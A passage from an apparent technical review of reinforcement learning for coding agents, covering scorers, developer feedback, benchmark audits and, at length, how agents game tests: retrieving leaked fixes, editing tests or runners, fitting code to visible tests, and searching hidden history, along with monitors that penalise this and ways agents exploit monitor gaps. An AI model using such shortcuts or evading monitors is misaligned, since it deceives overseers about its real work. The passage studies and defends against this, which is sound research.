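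The same scorer produced larger gains when it chose among 32 finished attempts. One model rose from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%. Selection takes far more computation at the time of use, since the agent must attempt each issue 32 times, but it doesn't train the agent to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

### Judging web pages by using them

Web pages give an example of training against such mistakes. A page can run without errors and still look bad or have a menu that doesn't open, so ordinary tests cover little of what matters. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge from the Qwen team that reads the source code, looks at screenshots and works through a checklist. The checklists averaged 26 items, 38% of them on function and the rest on matters such as content, layout and visual quality.

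Across 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on the model behind it. When comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If ties count as a third outcome, guessing would do about as well. The version with the higher rank correlation agreed with people less often on these single comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides the judge's errors on individual pages, but RL would train the model on those errors.

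When the team used static judges as the reward, models learned to write more and more styling code and JavaScript. The extra code raised the judge's score without a matching improvement in the pages. The team's alternative is a judge that uses the page in three stages:

1. A planner reads the task, the checklist and information about the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
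2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

The planner writes all its actions in advance because deciding them one by one would take more computation and let errors accumulate. With this reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The judge still receives the source code, so length could in principle still influence its scores, but the recording now shows when a button does nothing.

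The team also used the judge to improve a model without RL. They sampled four pages per task, kept those the judge favoured and fine-tuned the model on them, which raised a human-rated score from 78 to 84.

In another experiment, the team had an agent evaluate whole software projects and found that it often read the code without running it. It also sometimes repaired a project before grading it, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects on 67% of tasks, up from 58%. An even more detailed version of the instructions lowered this to 60%.

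### Learning from developers' replies

Users often know what they wanted better than a test or rubric can express it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, then had a model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The engineers usually moved on to the next request when the work was good and objected when it wasn't.

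The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, since a strengthening agent could learn to exploit it. Instead they trained directly on the conversations, treating everything the agent did in answer to one request as a span. Three methods used the data differently:

- Plain fine-tuning imitated every span.
- Reweighted fine-tuning imitated spans with positive replies slightly more (weight 1.2) and those with negative replies slightly less (0.8).
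- Span-KTO made the positive spans more probable and the negative ones less probable, and imitated the neutral ones.

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, works like DPO but doesn't need pairs. For each span it computes r, the logarithm of the same probability ratio that DPO uses, and compares it with a running average z. The loss for a span that drew a complaint is

L = −λ σ(β(z − r)).

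With λ and β at 1 and z at 0, the loss starts at −0.50 and falls to −0.67 when training halves the span's probability. For a praised span, the sign inside σ flips, so a higher probability lowers the loss.

On SWE-bench Verified, plain fine-tuning scored 54.2%, reweighting scored about one point higher, and Span-KTO scored 59.8%. On an internal repair benchmark, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. These figures compare each method's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

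Simply discarding the negative spans lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a span that ends in a complaint also contains many sensible steps. This is the same credit assignment problem as with test results, since a single reply doesn't show which of the steps before it were good or bad.

Span-KTO also improved the agent's behavior on tasks it failed to solve, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot encourage. On unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, efficiency improved by 34.5% and communication by 26.5%, as graded by a model.

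A developer's approval can still be wrong. They may try the two strings from the issue and move on to another request without noticing that `-05:00` still fails. The labelling model can also mislabel a reply, although its instructions are to label unclear replies neutral.

### Tie-breaker, gate or weighted sum

A developer who wants both tests and a score has three main ways to combine them. A tie-breaker ranks attempts with the same test result and never puts a failure above a pass, as in *SWE-TRACE*. A gate counts the score only after the tests pass, as in Posterior-GRPO. A general weighted sum, like the one in *SWE-RM*, lets a high score make up for part of a failed test. In GRPO with the usual division, they behave like this:

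| Combination | All attempts fail | Some pass | All attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | The score decides | The tests set the order, and the score adjusts it within each class | The score decides |
| Gate | No signal | The tests set the order, and the score ranks the passes | The score decides |
| Weighted sum | The score decides | The score and the tests compete, depending on the weights | The score decides |

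The tie-breaker suits hard tasks with reliable tests because it provides a training signal from failed attempts without ranking any of them above a successful one. It is safer without the division by the standard deviation, which turns small differences in score into large updates.

A gate is the better choice when the agent already solves most tasks, so few groups fail completely, and the developer mainly wants cleaner or more general patches.

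The case for a weighted sum is strongest when the tests are poor. If they reject a correct patch because of a hidden function name, a good scorer can restore some of the lost reward. A weighted sum also lets a bad scorer favour wrong patches. Masud and colleagues advise against sums in which a score can offset failed tests, and they ask developers to report how sensitive the results are to the weights. They also recommend watching for a reward that keeps rising while accuracy doesn't.

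Neither Han and colleagues nor Shum and colleagues compared their formula with the other two, so the choice rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments. A tie-breaker with a small, undivided score seems the sensible starting point for most repository training. As the agent improves and more groups contain only passes, the developer can turn off the score for those groups unless it has been shown to distinguish good patches from merely tidy ones.

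## Detecting and preventing gamed tests

An agent can exploit a scorer, but if it can run commands in a real repository, it can exploit the tests too. Weak tests sometimes pass a wrong patch by accident, whereas an agent that games the tests earns the reward by some means other than working out the fix.

### Kinds of gaming

The most direct way to game the tests is to find the existing fix. Most tasks come from merged pull requests, so the fix is usually public. An agent might download it, read a discussion that describes it, or find it in the repository's history if the task's builder left later commits there. For the date parser, the agent would copy the merged change to `parser.py`, and all 42 tests would pass. The patch would be correct, so nobody could detect the copying from the patch alone.

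An agent can also alter the tests or the software that runs them. If its edit to the date parser broke a leap-year test, the agent could change the test's expected answer or make the test runner skip the test.

An agent can also fit its code to the tests it sees, like the patch that handles only `+02:00` and `Z`. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a more elaborate case in published training data, where a patch checked for the random numbers that the tests generate and returned answers from a table.

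The line between gaming and ordinary work is blurred, since developers also read a project's history and look things up. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats a fix that the model remembers from its training data as honest work, while *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts writing code from that memory as gaming. Their rates of gaming are therefore not directly comparable.

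### Why RL strengthens whatever works

GRPO reinforces every action in an attempt that scores above its group's average, including a download. Suppose an agent looks up the fix in 5% of its attempts and passes 90% of the time when it does. The effect on training depends on how often its honest attempts pass:

| Honest attempts that pass | Share of all passes that come from looking up the fix | Average advantage of looking it up, before division |
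|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | +0.84 |
| 20% | 19% | +0.67 |
| 80% | 6% | +0.10 |

On the hardest task, the agent mostly learns from its successes to look up the fix, so it does this more and more often. Once it looks up the fix in half of its attempts, 98% of its passes come from doing so, and honest work gets almost no reinforcement.

An agent that searches for answers and finds none wastes turns, so training should discourage the search, but only in groups where some attempt passes. When every attempt fails, the agent isn't penalized for searching. The habit could therefore persist on very hard tasks long after a developer has removed the answers.

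*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks models' true reward during RL in an environment where they can cheat. Two models began to cheat when their true reward levelled off, and two others when it dropped. The timing is consistent with models turning to shortcuts once honest progress stalls, but for the models whose true reward dropped, the cheating may have caused the drop. The cheating carried over to other programming problems, though it was less common on the harder set, which *Countdown-Code* attributes to cheating being more difficult there.

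### The Qwen team's monitor

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tried to stop this during training. They had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then had an automated reviewer label suspicious behaviour in attempts by an internal Qwen-Turbo model:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
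| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up information about the fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Planning the patch around how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |

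Only the first two behaviours had above-average pass rates. The team concludes that cleaning the environment had made the other five less useful, and that active searches for the answer were the harder problem.

The table supports this only weakly, because it pools all tasks while GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time, and attempts that fit the code to the tests pass 50%. The latter would fall below the 60% average, yet training would reinforce them. Some of the labelled attempts may also be harmless. In one of the team's examples of changing the tests, the agent added a new test file to reproduce the bug.

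The monitor checks the record of each attempt against a list of patterns. The record contains the commands, network connections, uses of version control, files opened and edited, and final patch. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that could leak, and how the system should respond. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the system penalizes individual tokens, which lowers the reward for the shortcut.

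The team updates the list throughout training:

1. After each interval, they sample attempts by the current model, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. A reviewing agent reads these attempts and looks for new kinds of shortcut.
3. The team adds the ones that recur to the list and uses the new list in the next round of training.

The table compares a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. A pass counts as gamed if it triggers the monitor and clean otherwise. The last column is the total of gamed and clean passes.

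| Benchmark | Attempts that triggered the monitor | Gamed passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.5% → 2.1% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.2% → 1.6% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.6% → 0.2% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 37.8% → 1.3% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 40.2% → 60.5% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

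The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have picked the model that games them. The team saw the same problem during training. Without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high while clean passes dropped sharply late in the run.

The 20-point rise in clean passes came from gaming less often, not from solving a larger share of the tasks that the agent attempted honestly. The measure counts every gamed pass as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, 65% passed in the run without it and 61% in the run with it. This small drop doesn't show a loss of skill, because these attempts probably include more of the hard tasks in the run with the monitor.

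### Can the monitor measure its own success?

The same monitor was used for both training and measurement, so any gaming it misses is counted as clean. If a tenth of the clean passes relied on a shortcut missing from the list, the true average would be about 54%, but the table would be unchanged.

Training also makes this kind of error more likely. The penalty makes the monitor part of the reward, so the agent can learn to exploit the monitor's gaps, just as it can with a process score. Shortcuts that aren't on the list can still earn reward, and updating the list helps only with shortcuts that the reviewing agent recognises. The drop from 28.6% to 0.6% is good evidence that the agent stopped doing what the monitor detects, but much weaker evidence that it stopped gaming the tests.

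An independent check could use a different monitor, or remove the shortcuts and see whether the scores drop. Ludwig and colleagues did both, though with other models. They ran three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual in containers without later commits, varying the network access and whether the instructions told the agent to build its own solution. Three language models then judged each attempt by majority vote.

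| Instructions | Network | Attempts with gaming | Gamed passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 61–90% | 36–72% | 81–90% |
| Ordinary | Off | 59–91% | 15–26% | 71–77% |
| Work independently | On | 10–14% | 3–6% | 73–77% |
| Work independently | Off | 9–14% | 3–7% | 73–79% |

Turning off the network hardly changed how often the agents tried to game the task, but it made them succeed less often. The instruction made them try less often.

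Both changes led to similar overall scores, which suggests that those scores are close to what the models can achieve without gaming the tests. With ordinary instructions, removing network access lowered each model's score by only 9 to 13 points, far less than its share of gamed passes, so the agents must have been copying answers to many tasks they could have solved themselves.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer model from the same team, had the highest rate of gaming, at 90% with the network on. The Qwen team's monitor had flagged only 1.6% of an earlier model's attempts on this benchmark after training. Both figures can be right because the models and definitions differ, and there is no evidence that the team trained the newer model with the monitor. Still, gaming persists in at least one later Qwen model.

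The judges were the same three models that served as agents, which could bias the results. People who checked a sample of the Qwen model's attempts agreed with the judges 87.8% of the time about whether the agent had tried to game the task.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui tested whether models still look for the answer when the environment doesn't contain it. He chose 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times. The containers had no network access, no later commits and few installed packages. The agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything.

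Gui sorted the searches by how far they went beyond normal engineering:

- looking for commits made after the task's starting point
- digging through the version control system's internal storage for deleted commits
- searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests

Nearly every model tried at least one of these. The models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. In one attempt at a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. It searched the history, the network and the disk, then gave up searching and wrote its own plan.

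MiniMax M3.1 Flash made suspicious searches on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code looked up installed packages on one, a build system repair. Gui considers that reasonable for the task. Claude Opus 4.8 also looked up installed packages on that task and made no other suspicious search in its 60 attempts.

This is solid evidence that agents still search for the answer after it has been removed. How often they do so is less certain, because the most serious category includes listing system folders, which an agent might do just to explore its environment. The agents also couldn't edit code or test a fix, which may have led them to search more.

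Gui also reports that more models searched on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type to a list. But he measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between attempts. A task that every attempt fails would have no variation and count as easy, so the finding concerns tasks that the models solve some of the time.

Gui thinks models learned to search during RL in environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since training would reinforce successful searches, but he did not test it. Models could also have picked up the habit from human developers, who often check whether a later version has fixed a bug. Ludwig and colleagues' ordinary instructions neither allowed nor forbade outside solutions, and the agents searched much less when told not to, so unclear rules may cause at least some of the searching. A researcher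 could test Gui's view by training copies of one model in environments with and without leaked answers, then comparing how often they search when there is nothing to find.

### How many training tasks can an agent game?

Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the tasks. He gave the model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. He ran these patches in the tasks' containers, then compared each passing one with the reference patch on 6 to 12 other inputs. He counted a task as hackable if a passing patch gave different results from the reference patch.

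By this standard, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, but comparison with the reference patch showed that the attacker had written the correct fix on three of the tasks it counted as hackable.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
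| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate thus depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so an environment that seems safe with today's agent may not be safe with a stronger one. The last row is closest to training conditions, where the agent doesn't see the reference patch, though it usually doesn't see the fail-to-pass tests either. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on inputs not mentioned in the issue could be a valid alternative. The sample covers only two projects, so these rates don't describe training environments in general.

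Rajan also looked for wrong patches in data that developers had already used for training. In a sample of 873 successful attempts from SWE-smith, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on an input from the issue. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless, such as a change in ordering. The share judged to be wrong fixes was 5.4% for attempts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer NVIDIA collection based on tasks from SWE-rebench V2. No person labelled these cases.

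These rates are much lower than the rates at which an attacker can break tasks. An attack measures what an agent could learn to do, while the training data shows what agents did without being asked to cheat. The existing errors may do little harm. Rajan cites an experiment with GRPO on short Python programs in which weak tests changed later performance by only 0.2 points. A long RL run could do more damage if the agent discovers a shortcut and uses it more and more.

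### Countermeasures in order

A developer should start by removing the answers from the environment. This means deleting later commits, including copies that remain in the version control system's storage, and blocking the network unless the task needs it. An agent can't learn to rely on downloads that never work. However, cleaning the environment can't remove answers the model remembers. It also doesn't stop the agent from searching for them, as Gui's results show, so the agent might still search a developer's own machine after training.

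**Protecting the tests and grading.** The hidden tests should be added only after the agent has finished, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe. Grading in a fresh container with the original tests and settings is safer still. Only the agent's changes to the source code are copied in, so any tests it altered have no effect. Tasks whose real fixes change build settings need an exception. Neither measure stops an agent from fitting its code to examples in the issue. Preventing that requires additional tests with different inputs, such as a date that ends in `-05:00`.

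Developers should monitor for any gaming that remains, but false alarms make up a larger share of flagged attempts as gaming gets rarer. If an agent games 5% of its attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest attempts, slightly more than half of the flagged attempts are honest. Developers should therefore check a sample of flagged attempts by hand before penalising any of them. They should also check a sample of unflagged passes for new shortcuts.

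**A negative reward suits a gamed pass only when the evidence is unmistakable**, such as a download of the real fix. A reward of zero isn't always enough, because if the other seven attempts in the group fail, all eight rewards are zero and the agent learns nothing. Leaving the gamed attempt out has the same result. A reward of −1 gives the gamed attempt an advantage of −0.875 before division and each honest failure +0.125. But it would also punish a correct patch severely after a false alarm, so zero is safer for doubtful cases.

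The penalty should depend on the agent's actions, not on its written reasoning. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which some forms of process oversight made reward hacking increasingly hard to spot.

Telling a model not to cheat is also less reliable in training than in Ludwig and colleagues' tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) described several cheats to four models and asked the models not to use them. Because the cheats still earned the reward, all four learned to use them in most of the settings tested.

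**Audits need repeating as the agent improves.** They should also check the repairs. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A model acting as judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A new test should pass on the reference patch and fail on the exploit. With both checks, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

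### What gaming can teach beyond coding

An agent that learns to cheat on tests might also learn that cheating in general is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

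Three remedies made models less likely to generalise from cheating to other misconduct: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit or even request the cheating. Cheating then involves no disobedience, so the model is less likely to learn broader misconduct from it.

The study's main limitation is that its models had help discovering the cheats. Its training methods and environments are also private, so other researchers can't tell whether the result depends on them. Golechha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming contest problems with three built-in cheats. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

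Their overall measure is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests. It reached 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs where the instructions described the cheats, and 5.7% to 12.8% in the runs where models learned to cheat after reading about it in documents. In the 12.8% run, the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test, which accounts for most of the average. The control model for that run, trained the same way but without working cheats, had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

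In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the rate before any RL. Some of the harm may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. Anthropic did not see this effect. Together, the two studies show that cheating on code can lead to wider misbehaviour, but a developer can't assume that it will.

Golechha and colleagues also saw models reason towards an honest solution and then cheat anyway. They did this more often when training penalised them more heavily for drifting from the original model. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss such cases.

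Inoculation prompting may also hide some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested it on GPT-4.1, which was trained to write insecure code by imitation instead of RL. The training instructions told the model that it was malicious and evil. The model then behaved better in standard tests, but it misbehaved again when given harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. Developers who use inoculation prompting should test the model under many different instructions.

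Agents have also tried to game tests outside training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had devised a universal cheat for a cybersecurity test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick its scorer. Greenblatt carried out the investigation with two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR.

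### What guidance changes

Hints and restarts might reduce gaming on hard tasks by making honest work more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, when the honest pass rate rises from 2% to 20%, the share of passes that come from looking up the fix falls from 70% to 19%. The average advantage of looking it up falls much less, from +0.84 to +0.67. Guidance could therefore slow the spread of a shortcut that works, but wouldn't stop it.

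No direct test has settled this idea, so it remains a conjecture. Gui observed that models search after an honest attempt stalls, which supports it indirectly. Ludwig and colleagues' results are mixed. All three of their models solved fewer tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark than on SWE-bench Multilingual. With ordinary instructions and network access, one model searched more often on the harder benchmark (89% of attempts versus 61%), but the other two searched less often (56% versus 85%, and 75% versus 90%).

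Hints can also encourage gaming. If a hint written from the reference patch contains the key line, the agent earns the reward by finding that line and copying it. It might learn that hard tasks usually come with an answer somewhere, and look for one when the hints stop. This is also a conjecture, though constant hints did leave Nath and colleagues' mathematics model worse at working without them.

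In SPROUT, when a branch restarted from a failed attempt passes, training can reinforce the turns that the branch inherited from that attempt. If the agent looked up part of the fix before the restart point, training would reinforce the lookup even if the agent did not cheat afterward. The monitor should therefore check the whole history of a branch, not just the new turns.

To test both conjectures, a researcher could train one agent without hints, one with general hints and one with hints that reveal the fix. All three could then attempt hard tasks without hints in a sealed environment like Gui's. Any difference in how often they search for the answer would show how the hints had affected their behavior.

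## Checking whether the trained agent is better

A claim that guidance improved an agent is usually based on comparing the guided agent's benchmark score with a baseline's. To judge the claim, readers first need to know what a pass on that benchmark means. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and withdrew its support for both.

### What the audits found

The first audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

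In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require one particular implementation. As in the `parse_offset` example, one task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For instance, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems in one function, and the task's tests cover all three even though its description includes only one.

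The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of these could be solved honestly, a perfect agent would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the fixes in training. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce real fixes or exact details of the issue text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter name that the issue didn't give, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's later release.

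These flaws partly cancel when both agents start from the same model, because both fail the impossible tasks and begin with the same memorized fixes. If 16% of tasks are impossible, a 5-point lead on the solvable tasks becomes a 4.2-point lead overall. Memorization could still bias the comparison, because training could make one agent better at recalling fixes, and an agent that imitates a stronger model could pick up some of the fixes that model memorized.

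In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted this advice in July. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the true share could be higher if the filter missed some broken tasks.

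The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is suspicious. It means the model solved about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken ones, and 482 by the higher. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some of these have tests that check too little, a problem the agents found in about 30 tasks and the engineers in 69. The other passes presumably came from good guesses, remembered fixes or copying. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

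### The replacements

OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Three recent ones fit that description:

- The DeepSWE benchmark comes from the data company Datacurve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes its tasks as written from scratch and never submitted to the projects, so no public fix exists.
- Lu, Pan and colleagues at the company Cognition present a benchmark of whether a maintainer would merge the patch in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026).
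- Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describes change requests by practising engineers. Nearly half of the tasks come with extra patches, such as lazy or adversarial ones, which the grader must classify correctly.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | A hand-written program checks behaviour, not a specific implementation | 4 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | The patch must meet every criterion that would block a merge, and further criteria set the score | 5 |
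| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | Weighted criteria give partial credit, with some requirements that a patch must meet | 5 |

The evidence that these benchmarks grade accurately comes mostly from the companies that make them. Cognition claims that FrontierCode 1.1 has a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version "Not enough info". Datacurve reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests wrongly accept 8% of patches and wrongly reject 25%, but it sells a rival product.

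The new benchmarks also have few tasks, which makes small gains hard to detect. Pigott found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, even with five runs each. Some of the benchmarks are too hard for the small models that researchers usually train. The best open model in June 2026 scored 3.8% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, so a small model trained with guidance and its baseline would probably both score near zero.

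### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A maintainer can reject a correct patch. Suppose the agent fixes the date parser by adding a large outside package. All 42 tests pass, but the maintainer rejects the patch because the library is meant to work without other packages.

METR (2026) studied how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

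Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. The average merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Maintainers refused some patches over style or project standards, but refused others because the patches broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, so the study doesn't show that they can't write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR also found that merge rates improved more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

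*SWE-Gate* (September 2026) turns reviewers' requirements into separate tests and finds that many patches that pass the functional tests violate those requirements. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) shows that being merged doesn't prove that a patch is good either. Of 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster, nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

To test whether guidance helps, the most useful version of METR's study would have maintainers review patches from both agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. If guidance adds 13 passing patches and these are like the ones METR studied, only six or seven would be good enough to merge. A process score that rewards clean code could also raise the merge rate without changing the test score.

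### Passes reached by luck

An agent can reach a good patch through a bad process. It might edit the date parser six times, rerun the same failing script after each edit, and submit when the script happens to pass. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this a lucky pass in *AGENTLENS*. They measured how often it happens among 1,136 successful attempts by eight models at 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

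Their program first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges several other successful attempts at the same task into a branching map of routes that work. An attempt scores well if it follows one of these routes and moves from reading to editing to checking. Repeated edits and blind retries lower the score. On a scale of 0 to 100, a passing attempt below 47 counts as lucky and one at 70 or above as ideal.

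By this standard, 10.7% of the passes were lucky and 20.2% were ideal. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

The label "lucky pass" is broader than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid but unusual solutions. Another 41 look like incomplete fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests, which makes them possible false positives. The cutoff of 47 comes from a smaller set of attempts, where it best separated passes from failures, and a different cutoff would change the share of lucky passes. The measure is better for comparing two agents on the same tasks than for deciding whether one patch is sound.

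This score is also biased toward agents trained with a rubric that rewards orderly work, because the rubric encourages much the same qualities that the score measures. These agents would likely have a lower lucky share, but that wouldn't show that their patches were better.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test of guidance would meet these conditions:

1. Both agents start from the same model, train on the same tasks and use the same scaffold.
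2. Both get the same total computation, including the cost of writing hints, reading failed attempts, restoring snapshots and running scorers.
3. If a stronger model provides the guidance, another baseline trains by imitating that model's own successful attempts.
4. During the test, no agent gets hints, test diagnostics or restarts.
5. The results include both pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts.
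6. Gamed passes count as failures.
7. The developer repeats each training run with several seeds, which are starting values for the random choices made in training, and publishes the result for every task.

Guidance can require more computation than it seems to, and a fair comparison gives the baseline the same budget. Suppose the baseline and the guided method each make eight attempts per task, at 100,000 tokens per attempt. If a hint writer reads four failed attempts, the guided method processes another 400,000 tokens. If reading a token costs as much as writing one, the baseline should get 12 attempts. Reading is usually cheaper, so the price of the computation is a better unit for matching budgets than the token count.

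The imitation baseline matters because help from a stronger model can teach the agent that model's solutions as well as improve the agent's own practice. In Penaloza and colleagues' travel planning experiment, imitating the larger model before plain RL closed about a third of the gap to the guided versions.

Pass@1 and pass@k measure different things. Suppose one agent always solves the same 40% of tasks, while another has a 40% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 40%, but with four attempts per task, the first still solves 40% and the second solves 87%. If guidance raises pass@1 and leaves pass@k unchanged, it has made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Pass@k must also rise to show that the agent found new solutions.

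Gamed passes can reverse a result, as they did in the Qwen team's experiment with a monitor.

Repeated training runs show whether a gain came from the method or from one lucky run. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a 2.6-point lead could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the same average lead would be convincing.

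In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every benchmark leaderboard be similarly open and publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A paper about guidance could also report that second score. If the gain from guidance disappears on the cleaner tasks, the agent may have learned to satisfy flawed tests.

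### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose models A and B each attempt 500 tasks once. A solves 40 tasks that B fails, and B solves 27 that A fails. On the other 433 tasks, both pass or both fail.

A leads by 13 tasks, or 2.6 points. The 433 tasks add the same amount to both scores, so only the other 67 give evidence about which model is better.

The sign test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 40–27 would be if the models were equally good. Each of the 67 tasks would then be like a fair coin toss between A and B. A would win 33.5 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √67 / 2, or 4.1, so 40 wins is 1.6 standard deviations above average. A split this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 14% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

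The number of disagreements matters as much as the lead:

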